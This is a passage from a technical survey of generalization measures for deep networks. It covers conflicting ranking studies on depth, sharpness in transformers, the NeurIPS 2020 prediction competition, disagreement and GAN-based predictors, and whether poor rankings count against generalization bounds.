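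The granulated score Ψ avoids this problem because it compares only networks that differ in one setting, but it still depends on which settings the researchers vary and over what range.

### Two large studies that disagree about depth

The studies by Jiang and colleagues and by Dziugaite and colleagues used the same basic architecture, the same two datasets and many of the same measures. Their populations were nevertheless quite different:

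| | Jiang and colleagues | Dziugaite and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, in blocks | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Width, in filters | 192 to 768 | 200 to 400 |
| Learning rate for SGD | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Dropout | In two thirds of the networks | None |
| Weight decay | In two thirds of the networks | None |
| Optimizers | SGD, Adam, RMSProp | SGD |
| Training images | 50,000 for CIFAR-10 | 6,250 to 50,000 |
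| Main results | One dataset at a time | Both datasets together |

In 2019, several measures predicted very well how depth affected generalization on CIFAR-10. The path norm had a depth score of 0.934, meaning it ordered about 97% of the pairs of networks correctly. In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues tested a set of measures that included the path norm and found none that did much better than a coin flip, on average, when depth varied on CIFAR-10.

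The two studies agree about the path norm on SVHN. Its depth score there was 0.985 in the 2019 study, and it made no errors in the 2020 study. Their conflict is therefore limited to CIFAR-10, and something about those networks must explain it.

One possible explanation, which Dziugaite and colleagues mention, is dropout. Another is the amount of data. Three quarters of their combinations of settings used less than the full training set, and they traced most of one sharpness measure's failures when depth varied to small CIFAR-10 networks that overfitted badly.

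The size of the difference in depth may matter too. The 2019 study doubled the depth each time, whereas the 2020 study often compared networks that differed by a single block. Each block halves the resolution of the image, so five blocks reduce a 32 by 32 pixel image to a single position, leaving little for a sixth to process. No comparison between five and six blocks passed the 2020 study's noise filter.

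The populations differ in all these ways at once, so the published results can't show which difference is responsible. Rescoring only the 2019 networks trained without dropout would at least test the first explanation.

The same problem affects learning rates, where sharpness did best in 2019 and norms in 2020. The two ranges for SGD share only one value, 0.01. Both results could be right if a measure responds correctly to learning rates below that value and incorrectly to those above it.

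Some verdicts hold across different sets of networks. On average, the path norm did well and spectral norms did poorly in both studies. On CIFAR-10, most measures predicted the effect of width badly in both studies, while the path norm and the noise-averaged version of magnitude-aware sharpness did better. In a third set, the competition networks, larger spectral norms went with better networks at a fixed depth. Together, these results are stronger evidence against spectral norms than any single τ, even though the competition analysis used accuracy instead of the generalization gap.

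Jiang and colleagues warned that conclusions from an artificial set of networks might not hold for typical ones. The disagreement about depth shows that even two sensible sets of small convolutional networks can differ enough that conclusions from one don't hold for the other.

### Why the networks stop at the same loss

Both studies stopped training at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01, so that no measure could succeed just by reflecting the training loss. Stopping at a fixed training error would have served the same purpose. Jiang and colleagues preferred the loss because the training error fluctuates more during training and can't be used to distinguish between networks once it reaches zero, whereas the loss continues to fall.

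The rule also limits the training error. If a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so that image contributes at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the total loss. With an average loss of 0.01, the share of misclassified training images is at most

$$\frac{0.01}{0.69}\approx1.4\%.$$

In such a population, the generalization gap is almost the same as the test error. As Dziugaite and colleagues note, predicting which of two networks has the smaller gap then amounts to predicting which makes fewer mistakes on new data.

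Training to a target loss is convenient, but it excludes networks that don't fit their training data almost perfectly. Some of them use regularization or data augmentation so strong that they can't reach the target. Others could reach it, but a practitioner would stop training them earlier, when the error on held-out images stopped improving. Excluding these networks doesn't matter for a theory of why networks generalize *despite* fitting every training image, since it doesn't concern them, but it is a large omission for a general theory of deep learning.

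### When a small gap does not mean a low error

Language models are the most important case that the rule leaves out. Their training sets are usually too large to fit perfectly, so their training error stays well above zero. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) explains why this matters for ranking tests.

Suppose model A has a training error of 5% and a gap of 10 points, while model B has a training error of 20% and a gap of 4 points. B has the smaller gap, but its test error is 24%, compared with 15% for A. A measure that ranks models perfectly by gap would therefore rank the model with the higher test error first.

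Knowing the training errors as well doesn't solve the problem. If A's gap were 25 points, its test error would be 30% and B would be the better model, even though the training errors and the order of the gaps would be the same. Telling which model is better here requires the sizes of the gaps, which a ranking doesn't provide.

Yang and colleagues tested 28 measures on 360 transformers they had trained to translate, varying the amount of data, the size of the model and the training settings. They also ranked 51 published models from eight families, including BERT and GPT-2. Measures based on margins and PAC-Bayes bounds predicted the generalization gap well, but none of them predicted test performance satisfactorily. Measures that ranked the gaps well often ranked the models in the reverse order of their test errors.

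Measures of the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, such as the power-law exponent, predicted test performance more consistently than norms did. Martin and Mahoney are coauthors, so this isn't an independent confirmation of their theory, but it does extend the result to a very different population of networks. The measures also need no training data, which is useful because the data behind published language models are often unavailable. However, a measure computed from the weights alone gives a model the same value whatever task it is tested on, so it can't work everywhere. Yang and colleagues accept that such a measure can be useful only within certain classes of models.

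A PAC-Bayes theorem limits the gap between test and training error and doesn't predict the training error itself, so it would be unfair to fault the theorem for failing to predict test error. But the gap alone is a poor description of what needs explaining, since a network that has learned nothing also has a small gap. Deep networks are interesting because they combine a tolerable gap with a low training error, and comparing only well-fitted networks keeps the training error nearly constant.

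### Sharpness beyond small convolutional networks

Sharpness did best in 2019, so it has the most to lose from a change of population. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (from 2023) examined it in transformers and in larger image datasets. The main measure was

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\,\le\,\rho|w_i|}\;L_S(w+\delta)-L_S(w),$$

averaged over batches $S$ of 256 training images. It is the largest increase in loss that one can cause by changing each weight by at most a fraction $\rho$ of its own size, often 0.2%. The winning measure of 2019 also scaled changes to the weights, but it recorded how large a change the network could tolerate.

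The study compared only networks with the same architecture, which should have made the task easier. Sharpness still did badly in all three collections:

- **Image transformers trained on ImageNet (56 networks).** Test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. One version of the measure separated the networks trained with dropout or a similar method from the rest, but this division didn't match the division into good and bad networks. With another version, the flattest networks tended to have the highest errors.
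- **CLIP models adapted to ImageNet (72 networks).** CLIP is a model that had already learned from a much larger collection of images. Sharpness didn't identify the best networks on ordinary test images, and on unusual images, such as sketches, the sharper networks did better.
- **BERT models adapted to a language task (50 networks).** These differed only in random seed. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

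A defender of sharpness could object that many of these networks hadn't fitted their training data, and that the main comparison used test error instead of the gap between training and test error. A further experiment addresses both objections by training 200 residual networks and 200 image transformers on CIFAR-10 and keeping only those with a training error of at most 1%. For these networks, the gap and the test error are nearly equal.

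Among residual networks that used the same data augmentation, flatter ones generalized better. The relationship did not hold across different kinds of augmentation, where τ was 0.30 for one version of sharpness and −0.36 for another. This resembles the paradox in the competition data, with augmentation in place of depth. The 2019 study left out augmentation to keep the training losses equal, so it did not include the comparison on which sharpness fails here. For the transformers, sharpness had no strong positive correlation with error even within the groups.

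The learning rate may explain much of this pattern. Residual networks trained from scratch and adapted CLIP models both ended up in flatter regions when the learning rate was higher. A high learning rate often improves generalization in these residual networks, so the flat ones do well. But it damages what CLIP had already learned and makes it worse on unusual images, so the flat CLIP models do badly.

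The learning rate, batch size and weight decay all influence how much randomness SGD adds to training, and the 2023 study argues that varying them reveals essentially one trend. Ψ includes them as three of its seven settings. Averaging the three and counting them as one setting lowers the 2019 score of magnitude-aware sharpness from 0.516 to 0.446 and raises that of the path norm from 0.311 to 0.350. Sharpness still scores higher, but its lead shrinks by about half.

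The data matter as well as the networks. The 2023 study shows this with a very simple model, in which each coefficient $\beta_i$ of a linear predictor is the product of two weights, $u_iv_i$. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case sharpness equals $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ and worst-case sharpness equals $\max_i|\beta_i|$. Suppose two predictors fit the training data equally well:

| Coefficients | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
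|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 1.5 |

Average-case sharpness favors the first predictor and worst-case sharpness favors the second. The first is more likely to generalize if only a few inputs matter, and the second if all of them matter about equally, so no fixed definition of sharpness can favor the right predictor for both kinds of data.

This example is much simpler than a deep network, but it makes the failures on ImageNet less surprising. The 2019 result is still good evidence about small convolutional networks trained from scratch without augmentation, but it isn't evidence that flatness explains generalization in transformers. The transformers in these experiments are also far smaller than the leading language models of 2026.

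### Corrupted images and the choice of architecture

For their 2026 benchmark on corrupted images, Nakai and colleagues trained three kinds of network: a simple network with three convolutional layers, a 32-layer residual network, and a network of the type both earlier studies used. They defined the gap as accuracy on ordinary training images minus accuracy on corrupted or gradually altered test images.

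One new family of measures was based on *calibration*, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated network that is 90% confident about each of 100 images gets about 90 right. Nakai and colleagues computed calibration on the original CIFAR-10 training images and checked whether it predicted the gap on corrupted ones.

The calibration measures had a Ψ of 0.355 for the architecture from the earlier studies, 0.044 for the simple network, and 0.092 for the residual network. If Nakai and colleagues had tested only that first architecture, as their predecessors did, they would probably have reported calibration as a promising predictor. But architecture may not fully explain the difference, because they varied depth and width only in the networks where calibration did well.

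Sharpness held up better. Each measure was used to pick one network from a set, and the pick was scored from 0 (the smallest gap in the set) to 1 (the largest). The best sharpness measure averaged 0.132, compared with 0.178 for choosing by accuracy on held-out ordinary images and 0.394 for picking at random.

The advantage of sharpness over held-back accuracy is uncertain. The 95% intervals, 0.084 to 0.188 for sharpness and 0.111 to 0.255 for held-back accuracy, overlap considerably, and they don't account for networks shared between some of the 26 sets. Both methods chose a network from the best fifth in 15 of the 26 sets. Sharpness is attractive in practice because it needs no held-back images, while the accuracy check used a fifth of the labeled training data.

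The test favors networks with a smaller gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on corrupted ones, even when both accuracies are lower. A network with 80% accuracy on training images and 60% on corrupted ones does better on the test than a network with 100% and 75%, although most people would rather use the second. The 0.01 cutoff on training loss partly avoids this problem by limiting the comparison to networks that fit their training images almost perfectly. Among those networks, a clearly smaller gap should also mean higher accuracy on corrupted images.

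But the cutoff affects which measures look best. With it, calibration measures and gradient-based measures did almost equally well on average, at 0.223 and 0.221. When Nakai and colleagues included the poorly fitted networks as well, the gradient-based measures did better than the calibration measures.

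## Can a predictor win without a theory?

The program that won the NeurIPS 2020 competition is not based on a generalization bound. Its designers were inspired by human vision, and it scored more than twice as high as the runner-up. The organizers had hoped to compare the field's theories, but they also welcomed "black-box methods", which Jiang and colleagues believed "tend to be more expressive and powerful".

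### How the competition worked

Each team submitted a short program that takes a trained network and its training data and returns one number, which should be larger for networks with larger generalization gaps. The organizers ran the programs on 550 networks, which they had trained to nearly perfect training accuracy. The networks formed eight groups, called tasks, which Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, describes as follows (there was no Task 3):

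| Task | Used for | Networks | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practice | 96 | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 67–86% |
| 2 | Practice | 54 | 73,257 (SVHN) | 70–95% |
| 4 | Leaderboard | 96 | 36,000 (CINIC-10) | 54–68% |
| 5 | Leaderboard | 64 | 36,000 (CINIC-10) | 25–67% |
| 6 | Final | 96 | 2,040 (flowers) | 58–74% |
| 7 | Final | 48 | 3,680 (cats and dogs) | 45–52% |
| 8 | Final | 64 | 60,000 (FashionMNIST) | 90–94% |
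| 9 | Final | 32 | 50,000 (CIFAR-10, with random flips and crops) | 84–93% |

Teams could download the practice networks and their test results. They never received the leaderboard networks, but they could submit up to five programs a day and see how each scored on them. According to CodaLab's *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), the competition's web page, this phase began on July 14, 2020, and the final phase ran from October 22 to November 1. Only scores on the four final tasks counted, and teams learned these after the competition closed. The draft rules allowed one final submission per team, but in the end each team had three.

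To prevent cheating, the organizers gave the programs no internet access and banned using public datasets to look up answers. They also hid the choice of optimizer and removed the dropout layers so that a program could not read these settings directly.

The official score was the conditional mutual information between a measure and the gap, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the tasks. A measure that orders 77% of the pairs correctly in every group scores roughly 22. The organizers provided two baselines. One was the VC dimension, which scored 0 on both practice tasks. The other was the true gap with added noise, which they expected few entries to beat.

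### The winning entry

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, start from a theory about human vision. We recognize an object from many angles, they argue, because the brain describes it consistently and keeps that description well apart from those of other objects. A network that does the same should generalize well. Their winning measure combines two tests of this idea:

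1. Run batches of training images through the network and record the activations (the numbers that a layer passes on) at one hidden layer.
2. For each class $i$, find the center of its activations and their typical distance $S_i$ from that center.
3. For each pair of classes, compute $(S_i+S_j)/M_{ij}$, where $M_{ij}$ is the distance between the two centers. The average over all pairs is a version of the Davies–Bouldin index, a standard measure of how well data form clusters. A low value means tight, well-separated clusters.
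4. Blend pairs of training images from the same class, half and half, and count the share of blends that the network misclassifies.
5. Multiply the index by this share.

Suppose a network has two classes with spreads of 2 and 3 and centers 10 apart, and it misclassifies 4% of the blends. The measure is $0.5\times0.04=0.02$. A second network with spreads of 4 and 4, the same distance between centers, and 10% errors on the blends gets $0.8\times0.1=0.08$, so the measure predicts a larger gap for it.

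The index is a ratio, so multiplying all the activations by ten doesn't change it, and one can compare layers of different sizes. Images are blended within a class because networks that haven't trained on blends of, say, a frog and a truck tend to misclassify them however well they generalize. Blends within a class can also expose wrong labels. If a picture of a truck is labeled "frog", the network is likely to misclassify a blend of it with a picture of a frog.

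Natekar and Sharma say they offer practical measures "instead of providing theoretical bounds". Their ideas about vision also don't settle important choices, such as which layer to measure. On Task 1, the clustering index alone scored 1.76 when they computed it at the first layer and 25.22 at the third layer from the end. They expected deeper layers to be more informative, because early layers mostly detect edges and simple shapes, but they still recommend the first layer for comparing networks of unknown design. A theory that explained why clustering matters would presumably also predict where in the network to measure it.

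### The results on hidden networks

Lassance, Béthune and colleagues, who came third out of 24, give the top three final scores as 22.92, 10.16 and 9.99 in *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (2020). The table compares the final scores of these and some other measures with their averages on the leaderboard tasks.

| Measure | Leaderboard tasks | Final tasks |
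|---|---|---|
| Winning measure | 23.9 | 22.9 |
| Winning team's margins on blended images | 38.9 | 13.9 |
| Winning team's margins on altered images | 35.0 | 9.3 |
| Runner-up | 41.4 | 10.2 |
| Third place | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Fifth place | 1.5 | 6.5 |

The leaderboard was a poor guide to the final result. Mouton cites a drop of 41% for the winning solution and 76% for the runner-up. The 41% figure seems to compare two different measures, since the final score of 22.9 is 41% below the 38.9 that the winning team reached on the leaderboard with margins on blended images. The winning measure's own score hardly dropped. The team used its three final submissions for three different measures, and the one with the lowest leaderboard score won. With only one submission, the team might well have chosen the blended-image margins, which would still have won, but by much less.

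The runner-up shows how such drops happen. Aithal K, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, altered the training images and penalized a network whenever its prediction changed. The penalty was 1 point if the image was only made brighter, 6 if it was flipped, and 12 if it was flipped with stronger colors. They set these values by trial and error. A team could submit five times a day during the 100-day leaderboard phase, so it could have received up to 500 scores, giving it many chances to fit a measure to two groups of networks.

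According to Mouton, the organizers found that measures that test networks on altered images were especially prone to this kind of overfitting. One reason was that an alteration may suit one dataset but not another. For example, strengthening colors does nothing to the gray images in Task 8. Another was that some networks had already trained on altered images, as in Tasks 6, 7 and 9. A network trained on flipped pictures will probably recognize them even if it generalizes poorly in other respects.

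Lassance and colleagues had a similar result before the final phase. They connected training images with similar activations and measured how often the connections joined images from different classes. One version scored 32.6 on the practice tasks but 0.37 on the leaderboard tasks. They switched to a simpler version that also used blended images, and say they don't know which parts matter most.

Measures closer to existing theories did not do well either. In *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020) wanted "theoretically grounded measures" and avoided fitting coefficients. They came fifth with a measure of how strongly noise added to one layer's activations disturbs the next layer, which is related to some recent bounds. This measure scored 6.5 on the final tasks, while their three margin measures scored between 1.3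 and 4.0. On the leaderboard tasks, however, the noise measure had scored only 1.5 and one of the margin measures had scored 9.4.

This is weaker evidence against the theories than the final ranking suggests, because the competition compared only what teams chose to submit. It also doesn't show that the winning measure is better everywhere. That measure scored 0.00 on Task 1, while sharpness and two norm measures scored between 1.5 and 2.8 in Natekar and Sharma's own tests.

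The organizers did not claim to have found an explanation. They still wrote in *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021) that conventional statistical learning approaches "fall short of providing a satisfactory explanation" of why deep learning works. Mouton takes the drops in score as a sign that current measures aren't robust enough to work across architectures and datasets.

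After the competition, the organizers released all the networks and their test results, which made research easier but meant that the final tasks could no longer serve as a hidden test. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) blended training images in varying proportions and summarized how quickly accuracy fell, using a statistic modeled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality. Its best measure averaged 24.2 on the final tasks, slightly above the winner. But Mouton objects that later researchers don't seem to have kept the final tasks separate while developing their measures.

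### Comparing two copies of a network

A second network and some unlabeled images allow a more accurate estimate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same architecture twice on the same training set, changing only the randomness of SGD. They counted how often the two networks disagreed on test images, without using the labels. This disagreement rate was close to the test error.

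Nakkiran and Bansal reported a similar equality in 2020, but for networks trained on separate training sets, which halves the data available to each. With a single training set, the method requires only a second training run. According to Nagarajan, disagreement also captures very small differences in test error between networks of different width and depth, which many of the measures in the ranking studies failed to predict.

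It isn't obvious why this should work, because two networks could agree and both be wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues explain it by calibration, here a property of many training runs taken together. Let $p_k(x)$ be the share of runs that assign image $x$ to class $k$. Two independent runs then agree on $x$ with probability $\sum_k p_k(x)^2$. Now suppose that the shares are calibrated, so that when 80% of the runs answer "ship", the image really is a ship 80% of the time. A run answers $k$ with probability $p_k$ and is right with probability $p_k$ when it does, so its accuracy is also $\sum_k p_k^2$. Therefore

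$$\text{disagreement}=1-\sum_k p_k^2=\text{error},$$

averaged over images and runs.

If 80% of the runs label each image in a set a ship and 20% label it a truck, two runs agree on 68% of the images ($0.8^2+0.2^2$) and disagree on 32%. If 80% of the images are ships and the rest are trucks, each run is also wrong 32% of the time. But if every run labels all of these images ships, the disagreement falls to zero while the error falls only to 20%.

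Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reproduced the work and found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises. This is a serious limitation because it makes the estimate less reliable on the data where a warning would be most useful. Checking the calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal also simplified the proofs and argued that the result is straightforward in probabilistic terms.

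### Making an artificial test set

In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) predicted a classifier's test accuracy from its accuracy on artificial images. They generated new labeled images with a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on the classifier's own training set. In a GAN, a discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while a generator learns to produce images that are harder to distinguish.

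For a varied collection of CIFAR-10 classifiers, the predicted and true accuracies had a Kendall's τ of 0.85. On six of the competition's tasks, the method scored as follows:

| Task | Winning measure | Best measure from the top three teams | Artificial test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 62.6 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 48.3 | 34.7 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 57.8 | 52.8 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 34.6 | 53.6 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 16.2 | 30.3 |
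| 9 | 25.9 | 20.8 | 33.5 |

(The third column leaves out the winning measure.)

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues' method beat the winning measure on all six tasks they tested, without any tuning for those tasks. They left out Tasks 6 and 7 because the GAN didn't train well on such small datasets with uneven classes. The winning measure had its best result, 44.0, on Task 6. They also note that the GAN's default settings may already have been engineered for datasets like CIFAR-10, so the method may have benefited from earlier tuning on similar images.

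The method also did better than margins on the 756 networks from the 2018 margin study. On networks left out of the fit, it explained 99.5%, 92.1% and 99.3% of the variance in the three sets, compared with 90%, 81% and 96% for the margin distributions.

These results are surprising because GANs often produce much less variety than the real data contain, and their images are of limited use for training classifiers. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues offer a partial explanation, based on comparing the activations that real and artificial images produce just before a classifier's last layer. In classifiers with at least 97% training accuracy, the activations for artificial images were closer to those for test images than to those for training images, even though the GAN had learned only from the training images. Perhaps a classifier responds unusually to the images it has fitted, and it has fitted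 neither the artificial images nor the test images. That still doesn't explain why a GAN produces images of about the right difficulty, and Zhang, Gupta and colleagues know of no theory that fully explains it.

### Learning to predict accuracy from weights

The last approach predicts a network's test accuracy from its weights alone, without using any images. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained a regression model to do this using many small networks with known accuracies. *A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling* (2022) gives the number as 32,000 four-layer networks. With only a few simple statistics of the weights, the model reached an $R^2$ above 0.98. It could also rank networks trained on a dataset that was absent from its own training data.

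An $R^2$ of 0.98 is high, but it can't be compared with a competition score because Unterthiner and colleagues predicted accuracy, not the generalization gap. If some networks in a collection fit their training data much better than others, a regression on the weights might predict accuracy mainly by detecting that difference. This would have helped little in the competition, where all the networks fitted their training data. The weights may also reflect the training settings. For example, weight decay makes weights smaller, so a regression can learn to associate small weights with good accuracy even if their size does not itself affect accuracy. The competition's score holds some settings fixed to reduce this problem.

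The later paper *A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling* applies the idea to a large network pretrained on ImageNet. It extracts features from the network and uses the network's weights after a few passes through a new dataset to predict its final accuracy. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Complexity Measures*, had gone further and trained a neural network to be the generalization measure, using experience from many learning tasks. Its output can be added to the training loss as a regularizer, but this doesn't explain why the measure works.

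### Finding a regularity or measuring the gap again

A theorist can treat a successful predictor as a new regularity that theory should explain. Alternatively, a theorist can say that the predictor is only another way to measure the generalization gap, so it explains no more than an ordinary test set does.

Disagreement is the best example of the first. Nakkiran and Bansal found the equality by experiment, and within about a year Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues had derived it from calibration. Because that derivation takes only a few lines, most of what remains to be explained is why networks trained by SGD are calibrated as a group. This question is more specific than why they generalize, and theorists can study it separately, so the predictor helped the theory.

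Mouton's later work on margins is a more modest example. The distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary had been a poor predictor of generalization. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), which Mouton wrote with Theunissen and Davel, measures this distance only along the directions in which the training images vary most. Mouton reports that this restricted margin generally predicts better than all other margin measures and beats other recent measures on the competition's networks. If this result holds on new networks, a margin bound may need to account for the structure of the images.

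The artificial test set fits the second response better. Mouton finds it hard to count the test set as a complexity measure, because it doesn't link generalization to any characteristic of the network. If a classifier gets 14% of the artificial images wrong, we have a good estimate of its test error, but we know no more than before about why it has that error. The result does reveal a regularity about GANs, which is interesting but a different subject.

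The winning entry falls between the two. Its blended images serve as a crude artificial test set, while its clustering index describes the network's internal activations. On Task 2, errors on the blended images alone scored 22.8 and the index alone scored 8.0, compared with 32.1 for their product. Most of the success on that task therefore came from the part that resembles a test, although the index improved the score. Natekar and Sharma don't report separate final scores for the two parts, so it is unclear which part was responsible for the win.

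### What a predictor may use

Each of these predictors uses different information:

| Predictor | Networks | Images | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | The network itself | Training images | None when predicting, but practice and leaderboard scores during design |
| Disagreement | The network and a second copy | Unlabeled new images | None, unless one checks the calibration |
| Artificial test set | The network and a GAN | Training images | None when predicting |
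| Regression on weights | The network and many others | None when predicting | Accuracies of the other networks |

Without rules about what information a predictor may use, the contest would be pointless, because measuring the error on labeled test images would always win. The rules also determine what we can conclude from a success. A good ranking must reflect something about each network and its training data if the program receives only those, one network at a time, and has never been adjusted to similar networks. But if the program has learned from the test results of thousands of other networks, its ranking may reflect only what those networks had in common.

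The competition's rules dealt well with the most obvious leaks, but they couldn't stop teams from learning from the leaderboard. A predictor can also follow a rule about inputs without explaining generalization. For example, it can measure the network's accuracy on an artificial test set generated by a GAN, which requires only the network and its training data, apart from any earlier tuning of the GAN.

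Strict rules can also exclude good explanations. The competition hid the optimizer, so a program based on a theory in which the optimizer matters could at best infer it from the weights. The programs could not measure disagreement between networks, because they received no unlabeled test images and no second trained copy of the network.

That second copy can provide information that a single network doesn't contain. In the proof by Gastpar and colleagues, no estimate based on one classifier and its training set can distinguish the lucky algorithm, which favors the correct labeling and has an error of 0%, from the random one, which has an error of about 25%. But if we run each algorithm twice, the lucky one gives the same labeling both times, while the random one gives two labelings that differ on about half of the unseen images. Half of all the images are unseen, so the two labelings disagree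 on about 25% of the total. For both algorithms, the disagreement between runs equals the error.

This method would fail for an algorithm that always learned the same wrong labeling, because its two runs would agree perfectly. SGD could have behaved that way on photographs, but in these experiments the disagreement between its runs is close to the test error. That match depends on both SGD and the data, and a theory of generalization should be able to explain it.

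## Does a failed ranking count against the theory?

In the 2019 study, the spectral bound ordered only 23% of the pairs of networks correctly. The bound is a theorem, so a bad ranking can't contradict it, and the ranking doesn't by itself show that spectral norms fail to explain why networks generalize. Whether the result counts against the theory depends on what the theory includes beyond the theorem and on how faithfully the measure represents the theory.

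### An upper bound does not promise an order

Suppose network A has a generalization gap of 5%, and a theorem guarantees that the gap is below 90%. Network B has a gap of 10%, and the same theorem guarantees a gap below 60%. Both guarantees hold, but ranking the networks by their bounds wrongly predicts that B generalizes better than A.

Let $g$ be a network's gap, $b$ its bound on the gap, and $s=b-g$ the slack between them. Then

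$$b_B-b_A=(g_B-g_A)+(s_B-s_A).$$

In the example, this is $-30=5-35$. The ranking fails because the slacks differ by 35 points and the gaps by only 5. The theorem guarantees that the slack isn't negative, but not that it is similar for both networks. A very loose bound can therefore rank networks perfectly if its slack hardly varies, while a much tighter one can rank them badly if their gaps are nearly equal, as happened with Dziugaite and Roy's six MNIST networks. A theorist also can't assume that the slack is always about the same, because subtracting it would then give the accurate estimator that Gastpar and colleagues proved impossible.

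An experiment would contradict the theorem itself only if it found generalization gaps above their bounds more often than the theorem allows. Jiang and colleagues set the allowed failure probability at 1%. No experiment could contradict a bound of 450%, because the gap between two error rates cannot exceed 100%.

This defense is correct, but it limits what a bound can explain. Jiang and colleagues write that bounds mathematically establish a monotonic relationship between a measure and generalization. Strictly, a bound establishes a monotonic relationship between the measure and an upper limit on the generalization gap. Someone who says that A generalizes better than B *because* A has smaller norms is also claiming that larger norms usually go with larger gaps. No upper bound implies this additional claim, and the ranking test checks it.

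A theorist could instead claim only that a small norm is enough for a small gap. The theory would then not explain differences between networks, but it might still explain why a particular network generalizes, though only if its bound is non-vacuous.

Dziugaite and colleagues mention two standard defenses of loose bounds, that the constants are poor and that bounds are meant to identify qualitative phenomena or inspire new algorithms. A ranking test is a reasonable response to both because constant factors don't affect it and it can test qualitative predictions, such as whether the generalization gap shrinks with depth.

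### Between the theorem and the measure

To rank networks, researchers must first turn the theorem into a number they can compute, and any step in that process could cause a bad ranking.

| Step | How it could spoil the ranking | What the two large studies offer as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drop constants and layer sizes | Networks of different depth or width could change places | The full and stripped spectral measures had the same scores |
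| Replace the smallest margin with the tenth percentile | The two could order networks differently | The margin theorem permits it, at a cost of up to 10 points of training error |
| Use equal Gaussian noise on all weights | The bound could be much looser than necessary for some networks | Both studies also tried noise scaled to each weight's size, but neither optimized the noise numerically |
| Compare the result with the trained network's gap | PAC-Bayes theorems concern noisy networks, whose gaps could have a different order | Neither study ranked the noisy networks |
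| Estimate the quantities numerically | A poor estimate could misplace a network | Exact and approximate spectral norms led to similar findings |

The first row is useful to a critic of the spectral bound. Jiang and colleagues computed the full version of the bound as well as the stripped one, and the two had the same τ and identical scores for all seven hyperparameters. A defender therefore can't blame the failure on the terms that the stripped version leaves out.

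A defender of PAC-Bayes has a better case, because a poor ranking by the version Jiang and colleagues tested is weak evidence about the best bound the theorem can provide. The theorem holds for any distribution of noisy networks around the trained one, and Dziugaite and Roy got their good bounds by choosing a separate noise level for every weight. Jiang and colleagues used either equal noise or noise scaled to each weight's size, and they say that optimizing the noise numerically might have produced a stronger correlation.

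The last step is a problem for worst-case sharpness, because computing it requires finding the most damaging small change to millions of weights. Jiang and colleagues searched by following the gradient of the loss uphill, but the gradient is weak in a trained network, so they added random noise to get the search started. If the search misses the worst direction, the network looks flatter than it is.

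In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment tests a hypothesis together with all the assumptions needed to derive the prediction, so a failed prediction doesn't identify which of them is wrong. When a theory is tested by how well it ranks networks, the result can depend on which of two versions of the same measure is used. The product of squared spectral norms and its rebalanced sum always rank networks of equal depth in the same order, so six of their seven hyperparameter scores are identical. The seventh, for depth, is −0.909 for the product and 0.909 for the sum. Testing "the spectral-norm theory" on depth therefore requires first deciding which version represents it. The product is the version that appears in the bound.

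### A norm that predicts error without causing it

A measure can also rank networks well for years and then fail as soon as someone changes it directly. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier. Each training example has an input $x$ and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Among all weight vectors with

$$y\,\langle w,x\rangle\ge 1$$

on every training example, the machine picks the shortest.

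If the inputs have $p$ coordinates and there are far more than $p$ training examples, the VC bound is enough to explain why this classifier generalizes, however it was chosen. If we keep adding coordinates and the classifier still generalizes equally well, VC theory can't explain that, but a margin argument may. If some vector $w_*$ satisfies the inequality for all possible data, the machine's vector can't be longer than $w_*$. This gives a bound that depends on the length of $w_*$, the size of the inputs and the number of examples, but not on $p$.

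Nobody knows $w_*$ in practice, but one can use a similar bound with the norm of the learned vector instead. For example, suppose the inputs have a single coordinate. If the training examples closest to zero lie at 2 and −2, the machine learns a weight of 0.5. If they lie at 0.5 and −0.5, it learns a weight of 2. The larger weight means the classes are closer together, which makes mistakes on new examples more likely. The norm could therefore predict error well among machines trained on different data.

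Multiplying the first machine's weight by ten, from 0.5 to 5, makes its norm ten times larger but leaves its predictions and error unchanged. Dividing the original weight by ten makes a calculated "bound" proportional to the norm ten times smaller, but it is no longer a valid bound because the training examples no longer satisfy the inequality. Dziugaite and colleagues describe norms as the effect of the data and the machine interacting.

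Measuring the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example avoids this problem, because that distance doesn't change when the weights are rescaled. Deep networks allow similar rescalings, and more complicated ones. If a collection included many machines with artificially enlarged weights, the norm itself would rank them badly. That failure would refute the claim that large norms cause errors, but it wouldn't refute the bound, and the norm could still predict well for machines whose weights haven't been altered.

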